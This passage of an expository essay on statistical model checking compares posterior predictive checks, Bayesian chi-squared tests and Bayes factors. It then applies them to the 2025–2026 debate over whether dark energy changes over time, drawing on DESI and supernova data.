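*LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that posterior predictive p-values tend to cluster around one half even when the model is true. *Asymptotically well-calibrated Bayesian p-value using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* (2025) explains that the p-values come out too large, so the check loses power and often misses false models.

Gelman and colleagues had worked out an example of this themselves. For a linear model with k parameters, n data points and a flat prior, the classical test compares the lowest χ² with a distribution with mean n − k and variance 2(n − k). Their posterior predictive check in effect uses a distribution with the same mean but variance 2(n + k). With 250 data points, 200 parameters and a lowest χ² of 80, the result is three standard deviations above the expected 50 in the classical test, but only one in the posterior predictive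 check. They argue that an excess of 30 is large relative to 50 degrees of freedom but small relative to 250 data points, and may not harm the practical conclusions. An analyst who wants to know whether the assumed errors are correct should still use the classical test here.

Replying to a critic of these p-values in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, Gelman (2014) denies that there is a calibration problem, because the p-value is the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data. He prefers graphs in any case. Gelman (2010) writes that he checks models to understand how they fail to match the data, and has no interest in "rejecting" or "accepting" them. According to a passage quoted in *Gelman at the PSA* (2016), low power means only that the model fits that feature of the data almost automatically.

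The last reply works for the flat prior. One reading cannot conflict with a model that allows the bar to have any weight, so 0.5 is a reasonable answer. The reply works less well when the buyer has an informative prior. A reading of 103 conflicts somewhat with what the supplier said about the bars, and the check hides that conflict by moving the prediction towards the reading.

A simple remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and check it against the rest. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) reports that these holdout checks are calibrated under standard conditions. If the buyer weighs the bar again and gets 104 grams, the second reading has a p-value of 0.04 under the posterior from the first. But data kept for checking cannot improve the fit. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks*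 (2024) lists other remedies, including correcting the p-value after calculating it.

### Two Bayesian versions of chi-squared

Johnson (2004), in *A Bayesian χ2 Test for Goodness-of-Fit*, objects that analysts can seldom calculate the corrected p-values for realistically complex models. His test needs only one set of parameter values drawn from the posterior. The analyst uses these values to divide the range of possible observations into K bins expected to hold equal numbers of observations, counts the observations in each bin, and calculates Pearson's χ². In large samples, if the model is true, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom, however many parameters the model has. Fitting parameters normally reduces the degrees of freedom, but the randomness of the posterior draw exactly offsets this reduction.

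Two analysts with the same data can get different answers, because each draws different parameter values. Johnson therefore suggests repeating the draw many times and reporting how often χ² exceeds its 5% threshold. If the model is true, this should happen in about 5% of draws on average. This share is not a p-value, because all the draws come from one data set.

He applied the test to cases of lip cancer in 56 Scottish districts, using five bins and a threshold of 9.49:

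| Model | Share of draws above the threshold |
|---|---|
| All districts have the same risk, after adjusting for age and sex | 100% |
| Risks vary between districts (three versions) | 5.5% to 7.6% |
| Each district has its own unrelated risk, with a flat prior on its logarithm | 19.8% |
| The same, with a different vague prior | 4.7% |

The misfit in the third row is surprising, because a model with a separate parameter for every observation ought to fit easily. Johnson traces it to the prior, which is flat in the logarithm of the risk. This pulls every estimate towards zero, so too many observed counts look high.

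Lucy's statistic, the average of χ² over the posterior, is also designed to detect faults in the prior. For a linear model with normal errors and a flat prior, this average equals the lowest χ² plus the number of parameters k. Subtracting k gives the classical test, so the statistic adds something new only when the prior is informative. If the prior conflicts with the data, it pulls the posterior away from the best fit and the average χ² rises. An analyst can then repeat the calculation with a flat prior. If the model now passes, the prior is probably at fault. If it still fails, the fault is in the data or in the rest of the model.

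In Lucy's simulations, two experiments each measured the same quantity 100 times, and the posterior from the first became the prior for the second. With no faults, the average χ² exceeded its 5% threshold of 124.2 in 5.02% of a million trials. When he biased the first experiment by the standard deviation of one measurement, the share rose to about 50%.

That is weak performance, because a bias this large typically makes the averages of the two experiments differ by about seven standard errors, which a direct comparison would almost always detect. The average χ² is less sensitive because it includes the ordinary scatter of all 100 measurements. Lucy acknowledges that a more powerful test must exist and constructs one from the difference between the results with and without the informative prior.

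Lucy also tried a statistic based on the marginal likelihood, −2 ln Z without the constant terms. It was almost identical to the average χ² and exceeded the same thresholds about as often. Analysts who have calculated Z to compare models can therefore also use it to check fit, as Box proposed, provided the prior is not too vague.

### Learning how a model fails

Gelman and Shalizi consider checking the part of Bayesian practice that can falsify a model. Analysts use Bayes' theorem to work out the consequences of a model's assumptions, then check those consequences against the data. Gelman and Shalizi count the prior among the assumptions, so it can be tested too.

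Their examples come from political science. Gelman had fitted a model of American voting in which higher income raised the chance of voting Republican, on the model's scale, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that the effect was not the same everywhere. When he let it vary by state, he found that rich and poor people voted much more differently in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

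In another study, Gelman and Gary King started from the usual assumption that redrawing electoral districts shifts the bias between the parties by a constant amount. A graph showed that past bias predicted future bias much better in states that had not redrawn their districts. The main effect of redrawing was to reduce bias towards either party. In both studies, the researchers had not listed the better model beforehand, and they found it by looking at how the data departed from the model they started with.

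Gelman and Shalizi believe that all models in social science are false and that enough data would reject any of them, so they do not treat rejection as an achievement. They want to know whether a model fails in ways that would spoil its conclusions. They also see little use in calculating the probability that a model is true, partly because it is sensitive to priors, as described in the previous section. Given two plausible models, they would rather build a larger one that contains both than choose between them.

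In *Kind of Bayesian*, a response to these views, the cosmologist Jaffe agrees that scientists need a way to check a model without an alternative model. He says the methods work even though it is unclear what a tail probability means. But he sees no reason to stop comparing distinct models when their posterior probabilities make sense. This seems right for physics, where a question such as whether the photon's mass is exactly zero has a yes or no answer, and a larger model doesn't remove the question.

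### Rejecting a model without a replacement

Jaynes, Loredo and Trotta follow a Bayesian tradition in seeing no point in rejecting a model unless a better one is available. Scientists still have to make predictions, and they can't if they reject the only model they have. Jeffreys remarked that at every point in the history of the law of gravitation, a significance test would have rejected all the proposed laws and left astronomers with none.

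In a comment on Jaffe's post, Anton Garrett makes the related argument that people who reject a model have always thought of a rival, even if they don't notice. Suppose a theory predicts a straight line, and the data lie neatly on a line with a very different slope. Anyone would reject the theory at once, although no competing theory exists. Garrett argues that people immediately invent the hypothesis of a line with the slope seen in the data, and favor it in an informal Bayesian comparison. He concedes that nothing in the formal calculation corresponds to inventing this hypothesis.

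The statistician Mark Schervish, whom Gelman and Shalizi quote, concludes that pure significance tests have no role in Bayesian statistics. He argues that anyone willing to consider models outside the list should add them to it. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody could list every model that might be correct. Schervish's advice also doesn't include a way to detect when the list needs extending, which an analyst can do by checking for a bad fit.

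Both sides are partly right, as the orbit of Mercury shows. From 1859 astronomers knew that the orbit turned about 43 seconds of arc per century faster than Newton's theory predicted, and they had no satisfactory explanation until Einstein's general relativity in 1915. They were right to keep using Newton's theory in the meantime, since it was extremely accurate and nothing better existed. But they would have been wrong to conclude from the lack of a rival that it was almost certainly true. The anomaly was a good reason to look for another theory, or for an unseen planet.

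Sivia and Skilling take roughly this middle position. In Lucy's account of their textbook, scientists can use a small p-value qualitatively, as a prompt to think about alternatives. Lecture notes from CBMS-MUM (2012), a statistics conference, add that checking fit first helps an analyst decide whether the hard work of developing rival models and careful priors is needed.

### Giving the unknown model a likelihood

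Some Bayesians have tried to turn a bad fit into a probability that the list is incomplete. Starkman, Trotta and Vaudrevange (2008), in *Introducing doubt in Bayesian model comparison*, add an unknown model X to the list and define doubt as its posterior probability. They acknowledge that nobody can calculate the likelihood of X, but argue that scientists know roughly how well a good model should fit. For n data points they set

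ln P(D|X) = −χ²_α/2 − (k/2) ln n

Here k is the number of parameters X is assumed to have, and the last term is the penalty from the Bayesian information criterion. A true model's χ² stays below χ²_α with probability α. Setting χ²_α to the average χ² of a true model would be too strict, because scientists would then doubt a true model about half the time by chance alone. Starkman and colleagues therefore use simulations to choose α so that doubt in a true model rises in only 1% or 5% of data sets.

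One test of the method used data scattered around the line y = 0.1x, with errors of standard deviation 1. When the correct kind of line was fitted to 100 points, with α set to 0.95, doubt wrongly rose in about 14% of the simulations. Lowering that rate to 5% required an α of 0.987. A second test left out sloping lines and fitted a horizontal one, starting with a doubt of 1 in 100,000. With five or more data points, doubt rose in all 1,000 simulations to practically 1.

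With five points, doubt rises from 1 in 100,000 to even one half only if the horizontal line has a χ² of at least about 36 with 4 degrees of freedom, assuming that its best height is well inside the prior range. The p-value is then below one in a million, so an ordinary chi-squared test would also have detected the bad fit.

In general, doubt is closely related to that test. If there is only one listed model and neither it nor X has free parameters, doubt rises exactly when χ² is above χ²_α. Unlike the test result, doubt also depends on the prior doubt. Suppose such a model has a χ² of 160 for 100 measurements, and α is 0.99. The likelihood of X is then about 180,000 times that of the model. A prior doubt of 1% rises to 99.9%, and a prior doubt of 1 in 100,000 rises to 64%. But setting α to 0.95 would multiply the likelihood of X by another 300, so these figures depend heavily on α, which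 is chosen to control the rate of false alarms.

The formula also has a problem in principle: it gives X the same likelihood whatever the data are. No real model can predict every possible data set this well, because its probabilities must add up to 1. The posterior probability of X is therefore better treated as a warning signal than as the probability that a better theory exists.

Starkman and colleagues also point out that doubt will not rise if the true model makes almost the same predictions as a listed one, and that it doesn't detect unnecessary parameters. A later application, *Should we doubt the cosmological constant?* (2010), sets a stricter standard, under which a favoured model is genuinely in doubt only if its own probability falls while doubt rises. In a comment on Jaffe's post, Trotta called the idea "very much work in progress".

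### A working order

Scientists can use the two kinds of method in turn. The analyst with 10,000 coin tosses would first check each model on its own. The 60% model predicts about 1,000 heads too many and the 40% model about 1,000 too few, so both fail badly. The misfit is also large enough to matter in practice, which a small p-value alone would not show.

The next step is to use the misfit to find other models to add to the list. The share of heads is close to one half, so the analyst might add a model in which the coin is fair, and another in which its chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. Anyone could have proposed a fair coin before the first toss, but a model tailored to the data, such as a chance of heads of exactly 50.5%, would need either a much lower prior or a test on new tosses.

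The analyst can then compare the models. If they have equal priors, the fair coin is about 10⁸⁰ times as probable as the 60% model and 48 times as probable as the coin with an unknown chance of heads. The comparison would be worthwhile even if one of the original models had passed its check. According to lecture notes from the University of Maryland, a model with an acceptable χ² may still be much worse than one nobody has tried.

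Finally, the analyst checks how well the winning model, a fair coin, fits the data. In 10,000 tosses, a fair coin should give 5,000 heads with a standard deviation of 50, so 5,050 heads has a p-value of 0.32. But all the models so far assume that the tosses are independent, and the total number of heads cannot test that assumption. The analyst can test it with the longest run of heads, which is usually about 12 or 13 in 10,000 independent tosses of a fair coin. A run of 40 would lead the analyst to look for new models.

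## The current dispute over whether dark energy changes

Cosmologists are now applying both kinds of method to the same measurements of the expanding universe and reaching different conclusions. In 1998, astronomers studying type Ia supernovae found that the expansion is speeding up, and they call whatever causes this dark energy. The density of dark energy never changes in the standard model of cosmology, but it can rise or fall over time in the main rival model.

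In 2025 the team behind a large galaxy survey combined its data with other datasets and reported a preference of up to 4.2 sigma, a p-value of about 0.00003, for dark energy that changes over time. Bayesian comparisons of much the same data range from 28 to 1 in favour of changing dark energy to more than 5 to 1 against it, depending on which supernovae the analysts include.

### Two nested models

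Physicists describe dark energy by a number w, its pressure divided by its energy density. If w is −1, the density stays the same as space expands. If w is above −1 the density falls, and if w is below −1 it rises. The standard model, known as ΛCDM, fixes w at −1. The rival, w0waCDM, has two extra parameters:

w(a) = w0 + wa(1 − a)

Here a is the size of the universe relative to its present size, so a is 1 today and was 0.5 when galaxies were half as far apart. w0 is the value of w today, and wa controls how different it was in the past. Setting w0 to −1 and wa to 0 gives the standard model, so the standard model is nested within this one. No physical theory predicts this formula. Cosmologists use it because it describes a gradual change simply.

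The galaxy survey comes from DESI, the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, on a telescope in Arizona. Sound waves in the hot gas of the early universe left slightly more pairs of galaxies at one separation than at others. This separation has stretched with the universe, and astronomers use it as a ruler of known length. They measure its apparent size at different distances to work out how fast the universe was expanding at different times.

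DESI measures only the later part of this history, so cosmologists combine its data with the cosmic microwave background, which formed early on, and often with supernovae. Herold and Karwal (2025), in *Bayesian and frequentist perspectives agree on dynamical dark energy*, quote the DESI collaboration's estimates of w0 = −0.42 ± 0.21 and wa = −1.75 ± 0.58 from its own data and the microwave background. Taken literally, these values mean that dark energy grew denser until the universe was about two-thirds of its present size and has thinned since.

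### A 3.1 sigma result and nearly even odds

For DESI and the microwave background together, adding the two extra parameters lowers the minimum χ² by 12.5. The DESI collaboration compares this drop with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, whose tail area beyond x is e^(−x/2). The p-value is therefore e^(−6.25), or 0.0019. A normally distributed quantity has the same probability of falling at least 3.1 standard deviations from its mean, in either direction, so the collaboration reports 3.1 sigma.

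Ong, Yallup and Handley (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy*, first released in November 2025 and revised in May 2026, used nested sampling to calculate the marginal likelihoods. They took DESI's own prior limits, with w0 between −3 and 1 and wa between −3 and 2. The logarithm of the Bayes factor for changing dark energy, ln B, was −0.57 ± 0.26, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1 for constant dark energy. (The ±0.26 is only the numerical error of the calculation.)

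A drop of 12.5 in χ² adds 6.25 to ln B. Since ln B is −0.57, the penalty for the extra parameters must subtract about 6.8. This calculation combines two slightly different datasets, because DESI's analysis includes the Atacama Cosmology Telescope's measurements of how matter bends the microwave background, and Ong and colleagues' doesn't. When both teams leave out all such measurements, the conclusion is much the same, because the better fit adds 4.85 and the penalty subtracts about 5.2, giving an ln B of −0.38.

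Even with a more favourable prior, 3.1 sigma would not have been overwhelming evidence, because the limit based on the p-value alone puts the odds that dark energy changes at no more than about 30 to 1.

DESI's formula doesn't exaggerate the significance, so that isn't the source of the disagreement. In a companion paper, *The Bayesian view of DESI DR2 with unimpeded* (2026), the same three researchers tested the formula on DESI's measurements alone, for which χ² drops by 4.7. They simulated a million data sets from a model with constant dark energy, fitted both models to each one, and recorded the drop in χ². The drops followed a curve between the chi-squared distributions with 1 and 2 degrees of freedom. A drop as large as the one in DESI's data had a probability of 0.066, compared with 0.093 from DESI's formula.

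The more accurate p-value therefore counts slightly more against constant dark energy, at 1.8 sigma instead of 1.7. Yet ln B for the same data is −1.47, or 4.3 to 1 in favour of constant dark energy, because changing dark energy's better fit adds 2.35 and the penalty subtracts 3.8. Ong and colleagues see this as a case of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. They couldn't run the same check with the microwave background included because it would take too much computing.

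This table compares the DESI collaboration's results with theirs:

| Data | Drop in χ² | Significance | ln B | Odds if the priors are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | 4.7 | 1.7 sigma | −1.47 | 4.3 to 1 for constant |
| DESI and microwave background | 12.5 | 3.1 sigma | −0.57 | 1.8 to 1 for constant |
| The same, with Pantheon+ supernovae | 10.7 | 2.8 sigma | −1.70 | 5.5 to 1 for constant |
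| The same, with Union3 supernovae | 17.4 | 3.8 sigma | +1.37 | 3.9 to 1 for changing |
| The same, with DES-SN5YR supernovae | 21.0 | 4.2 sigma | +3.32 | 28 to 1 for changing |

The third column could never have favoured constant dark energy, since extra parameters cannot raise the lowest χ².

Ong and colleagues also convert the 28 to 1 in the last row into 3.07 sigma, which they call substantially weaker than DESI's 4.2. They get 3.07 by inverting the p-value limit, and they describe it as an upper bound on the significance. But the limit gives the highest odds that a p-value can support, so 3.07 sigma is the lowest significance that can support odds of 28 to 1. DESI's 4.2 sigma is above that minimum, so the two numbers don't conflict.

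Herold and Karwal compared Bayesian and classical estimates of the parameters, so their paper does not contradict all this, although its title seems to. For the classical estimate, they fixed w0 at one value after another, adjusted everything else to minimize χ², and kept the values of w0 for which χ² was within 1 of its overall minimum. They did the same for wa. The best-fit values were within 0.2 standard deviations of the Bayesian averages, and the widths of the classical and Bayesian intervals agreed to within 8%.

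This is good evidence that the estimates don't depend on the statistical method. But a smooth prior on w0 and wa assigns zero probability to the exact values −1 and 0, so the estimates cannot show how probable constant dark energy is. Zapata, Carrion and Garcia-Arroyo (2026) similarly argue in *Early against Late* that excluding parameter values does not account for the penalty for prior volume, and that including this penalty weakens the reported preference for changing dark energy.

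These results are therefore compatible. If dark energy is constant, a drop of at least 12.5 in χ² has a 1 in 500 chance of occurring. If dark energy follows the two-parameter formula, w0 is probably above −1 and wa below 0. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, constant dark energy now has a probability of 64%.

### When the data sets disagree with each other

The last three rows of the table use the same method with different supernova data, yet the odds move from 5.5:1 for constant dark energy to 28:1 against it. They change because of a disagreement about how much matter the universe contains.

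If dark energy is constant and space is flat, the share of the universe's energy that is matter determines the shape of its recent expansion history. Herold and Karwal list the share inferred from each data set under this model: 0.298 ± 0.009 for DESI, 0.315 ± 0.007 for the microwave background and 0.352 ± 0.017 for the DES-SN5YR supernovae, which come mainly from the Dark Energy Survey. The DESI and supernova values differ by about 2.8 standard errors. Fitting all three data sets with a single value raises χ² by about 7 for the supernovae, 3 for DESI and 2 for the microwave background. With w0 and wa free to vary, all three data sets are consistent with a share of about 0.32.

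Bayesians can measure this kind of agreement with a ratio of marginal likelihoods. For data sets A and B and a single model,

R = Z(A and B) / [Z(A) × Z(B)]

The numerator is calculated by assuming that one set of parameter values explains both data sets, and the denominator by allowing each data set its own values. If R is below 1, the data are more probable with separate values. *Cosmology Intertwined* (2022), a review of such disagreements, calls the comparison well posed but the physics arguably unrealistic, since a single universe can't have two different values for its share of matter.

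Taking the logarithm of R for each of the two dark energy models and subtracting gives

ln B(A and B) = ln B(A) + ln B(B) + (ln R if dark energy changes − ln R if it is constant)

The term in parentheses is the evidence that comes from better agreement between the data sets. We can use Ong and colleagues' results to calculate it for DESI and the supernovae, without the microwave background. DES-Dovekie is a recalibrated version of DES-SN5YR.

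| Contribution to ln B | With DES-SN5YR | With DES-Dovekie |
|---|---|---|
| DESI alone | −1.47 | −1.47 |
| Supernovae alone | −0.60 | −1.08 |
| Better agreement between the two | +3.63 | +0.92 |
| DESI and supernovae together | +1.56 | −1.63 |

Each data set on its own slightly favours constant dark energy. In the first column, the combined data sets favour changing dark energy only because it reconciles them. The recalibration removed most of the disagreement between the data sets, and with it the preference for changing dark energy. When the microwave background is added, ln B similarly drops from +3.32 with the original supernovae to −0.30 with the recalibrated ones.

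Ong and colleagues measured the disagreement between DESI and DES-SN5YR at 2.95 sigma before the recalibration and 1.96 sigma after it. They regard the first figure as significant because it is above 2.88 sigma, the level they would expect one of their 248 tests to exceed by chance. That threshold is lenient, because if the tests were independent, chance alone would produce an average of 0.8 disagreements of at least 2.95 sigma. Correcting known faults in the supernova data reduced the disagreement, which is a better reason to suspect that the data were at fault.

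*Supernovae Unite* (Camilleri, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes two of those faults. The original analysis approximated dimming by dust with a formula that is inaccurate for some kinds of dust. It also rounded a weight of one third to 0.3, which understated a calibration uncertainty by about 20%. The recalibration changed the dark energy results from supernovae alone by less than 0.2 sigma, but it lowered the significance of the combined result by about 1 sigma, to 3.2 sigma.

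A Bayes factor comparing two dark energy models can't show whether a disagreement between data sets comes from new physics or from a calibration error. If the comparison includes only constant and changing dark energy, and both models assume perfectly calibrated supernovae, any calibration error that changing dark energy happens to fit will count in its favor. A fairer comparison would also include constant dark energy with an unknown offset between nearby and distant supernovae. Critics of DES-SN5YR suspected such an offset, but its defenders replied that most of the apparent shift came from justified improvements to the analysis.

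Ong and colleagues conclude that claims of changing dark energy are overstated and come largely from tension with a single external data set. That tension explains the 4.2 sigma result better than the 3.1 sigma result, which uses no supernovae. DESI's supporters can also point out that χ² drops with every supernova catalogue and that the fitted values always lie on the same side of constant dark energy.

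The result also depends on which of several likelihoods is used for the Planck satellite's microwave background observations. Ong and colleagues' main result uses one called CamSpec, which gives ln B = −0.57 for DESI and the microwave background, or odds of 1.8 to 1 for constant dark energy. Another, called Plik, gives +0.48, or odds of 1.6 to 1 against it. Hergt, Henrot-Versillé and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency of standard cosmologies using Bayesian model comparison and tension quantification*, found independently that reasonable choices of microwave background and supernova data can reverse which model is preferred. They call it premature to claim that the standard model needs replacing.

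### How much depends on the prior

DESI's prior limits, which the collaboration chose for estimating parameters, cover an area of 4 × 5 = 20 in the plane of w0 and wa. Hergt and colleagues let w0 vary only from −2 to 0, which halves the area. Nearly all the values that fit DESI and the microwave background are still within these limits, so the change doubles their prior density and adds about 0.7 to ln B. That alone would move Ong and colleagues' result from −0.57 to about +0.1.

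When ln B is this close to zero, the preferred model depends on the choice of prior limits. With the original DES-SN5YR supernovae, however, halving the prior area would raise the odds from 28 to 1 to about 55 to 1, and doubling it would lower them to 14 to 1, so the same model is preferred either way.

In October 2026, Layton, Hall and Robertson tried a very different prior in *Exploring the Evidence for Evolving Dark Energy with the Jeffreys prior*. It comes from a rule that Jeffreys proposed in 1946, and is not the Cauchy prior he recommended for testing a mean. The rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the determinant of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply a model's predictions change, relative to the measurement errors, as its parameters change. The resulting prior doesn't depend on how the analyst writes the parameters, so using w0² instead of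 w0 would give an equivalent prior.

They compared it with a uniform prior that had w0 between −2 and 0 and wa between −2 and 2:

| Data added to DESI and the microwave background | ln B, uniform prior | ln B, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.06 | −11.54 |
| Pantheon+ supernovae | −1.05 | −10.57 |
| Union3 supernovae | +2.34 | −10.68 |
| DES-SN5YR supernovae | +3.65 | −5.52 |
| DES-Dovekie supernovae | +0.33 | −9.18 |

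With the DES-SN5YR supernovae, switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior changes the odds from 38 to 1 for changing dark energy to 250 to 1 against it. The estimates of w0 and wa hardly move. The changing model's average fit is better by 7.9 with the uniform prior and by 7.7 with the Jeffreys prior, but its extra information penalty rises from 4.2 to 13.2.

The penalty is so large because the Jeffreys prior puts most of its probability on parameter values that the data rule out. Its density is highest near w0 = 0 and wa = 0, where predictions are very sensitive to the parameters. With those values, dark energy would thin out exactly as matter does and the expansion would not be speeding up, but astronomers have known since 1998 that it is.

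Layton and colleagues argue that this prior is less arbitrary than a uniform one because it depends less on the limits. When they cut the allowed area for w0 and wa to a quarter, the logarithm of the marginal likelihood changed by only 0.1, compared with 1.36 for the uniform prior (close to the expected ln 4, or 1.39). But the result is stable because the probability stays concentrated near values that nobody expected to be right. The prior also depends on which experiments the analyst combines, so it can't represent what cosmologists believed about dark energy beforehand.

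The odds of 250 to 1 are therefore poor evidence for constant dark energy. Layton and colleagues say their analysis neither rules out changing dark energy nor shows that the Jeffreys prior is the right one. A physical theory that predicted likely values of w0 and wa would provide a better prior, but the two-parameter formula doesn't come from such a theory.

Results can also differ because both the data and the priors differ. For DESI, the microwave background and the DES-Dovekie supernovae, Ong and colleagues found odds of 1.3 to 1 for constant dark energy, while Layton and colleagues found 1.4 to 1 for changing dark energy with a uniform prior. According to Layton and colleagues, the team that recalibrated the supernova data got 5 to 1 for changing dark energy. That team used narrower priors than Ong and colleagues and added microwave background data from two ground-based telescopes. These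 results are all weak evidence at most on the scale Trotta uses.

### The supernova results of September 2026

In September 2026 Camilleri and colleagues combined the Pantheon+ and DES supernovae into Unite, a catalogue of 2,884, and analysed them all in the same way. They remeasured the masses of almost all the host galaxies. This matters because supernovae in heavier galaxies look slightly brighter even after the standard corrections, and Pantheon+ had measured the masses of nearby and distant galaxies inconsistently.

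Under constant dark energy, the new catalogue gives a matter share of 0.310, compared with 0.352 from DES-SN5YR and 0.330 from DES-Dovekie. The supernovae now agree well with both DESI and the microwave background on this number. One might have expected the case for changing dark energy to disappear, but it didn't. When Camilleri and colleagues combined all three kinds of data, they found w0 = −0.86 ± 0.04 and wa = −0.60 ± 0.18, with a drop in χ² of 13.6, or 3.3 sigma. (Comparing the highest likelihoods, without weighting them by the prior, gives 12.4, or 3.1 sigma.)

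Their ln B is only +0.44, or odds of 1.6 to 1 in favor of changing dark energy. The Laplace approximation shows why it is so small. Their prior limits cover an area of 13, and the square root of the determinant of the covariance matrix for w0 and wa is 1/315. The Occam factor is then 2π/(13 × 315), or about 1 in 650, which subtracts 6.5 from ln B. The better fit adds 6.8, so the approximation gives +0.3, close to the nested sampling result. With DESI's wider limits, the odds would be almost exactly even.

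The new work made the fit result depend less on the choice of supernova catalogue. With DESI's second data release, the significance had been 2.8 sigma with Pantheon+, 3.8 with Union3 and 4.2 with DES-SN5YR. After corrections to all three catalogues, it rose to 3.2 with Pantheon+ and fell to 3.4 with Union3 and 3.2 with DES-SN5YR. A companion paper about the galaxy masses, also titled *Supernovae Unite* (2026), reports that the three catalogues now agree, and that each points to changing dark energy at about 3 sigma "under a frequentist interpretation". The three results are not independent, because the catalogues share many supernovae and each result also uses data from DESI and the microwave background.

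One disagreement between the datasets remains, and it doesn't show in the combined estimate. If w is a constant that need not be −1, all the data together give w = −1.002 ± 0.017, which agrees with the standard model's value of −1. But the supernovae alone give −0.76, and the microwave background gives a value below −1. The combined value is a compromise outside the one-sigma range of either, and Camilleri and colleagues find strong tension between the microwave background and the other data under this model. Letting w change over time relieves that tension.

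They also warn against reading too much into the number of sigmas. About half of the error in modern supernova results comes from systematic uncertainties such as calibration, which needn't behave like random noise. The nearest supernovae were observed with many telescopes, and leaving out the closest 687 shifts the estimated matter share by about two standard deviations.

Opinion was still divided in late 2026. Lea (2026) quotes the view that "we have more evidence that dark energy may change over time" in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*, a news report on the Unite catalogue. In November, Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026) reported that the final results of another major galaxy survey don't quite fit the standard theory. In *Dark energy could be fading*, the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans told Schilling (2026) that she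 was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

The Unite Bayes factor alone does not justify such confidence. A cosmologist who gave changing dark energy a probability of 50% beforehand should now give it 61%, and one who gave it 10% should now give it 15%. Neither side has miscalculated, since 3.3 sigma and 1.6 to 1 measure different things. Cosmologists can still reasonably disagree about the prior limits and how far to trust the calibration.

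More precise data could make the choice of limits much less important. If all the errors were half as large and the estimates of w0 and wa stayed the same, χ² would drop by about 54 instead of 13.6. The penalty would grow by only ln 4, and the odds would be hundreds of millions to 1 in favour of changing dark energy. If dark energy is constant, the estimates should move towards −1 and 0, and the odds would typically be several hundred to 1 in favour of constant dark energy. More supernovae alone will not halve the errors, because only better calibration reduces the systematic part. One new survey has measured more than 400 nearby supernovae with the same telescope and filters that the Dark Energy Survey used for its distant ones.
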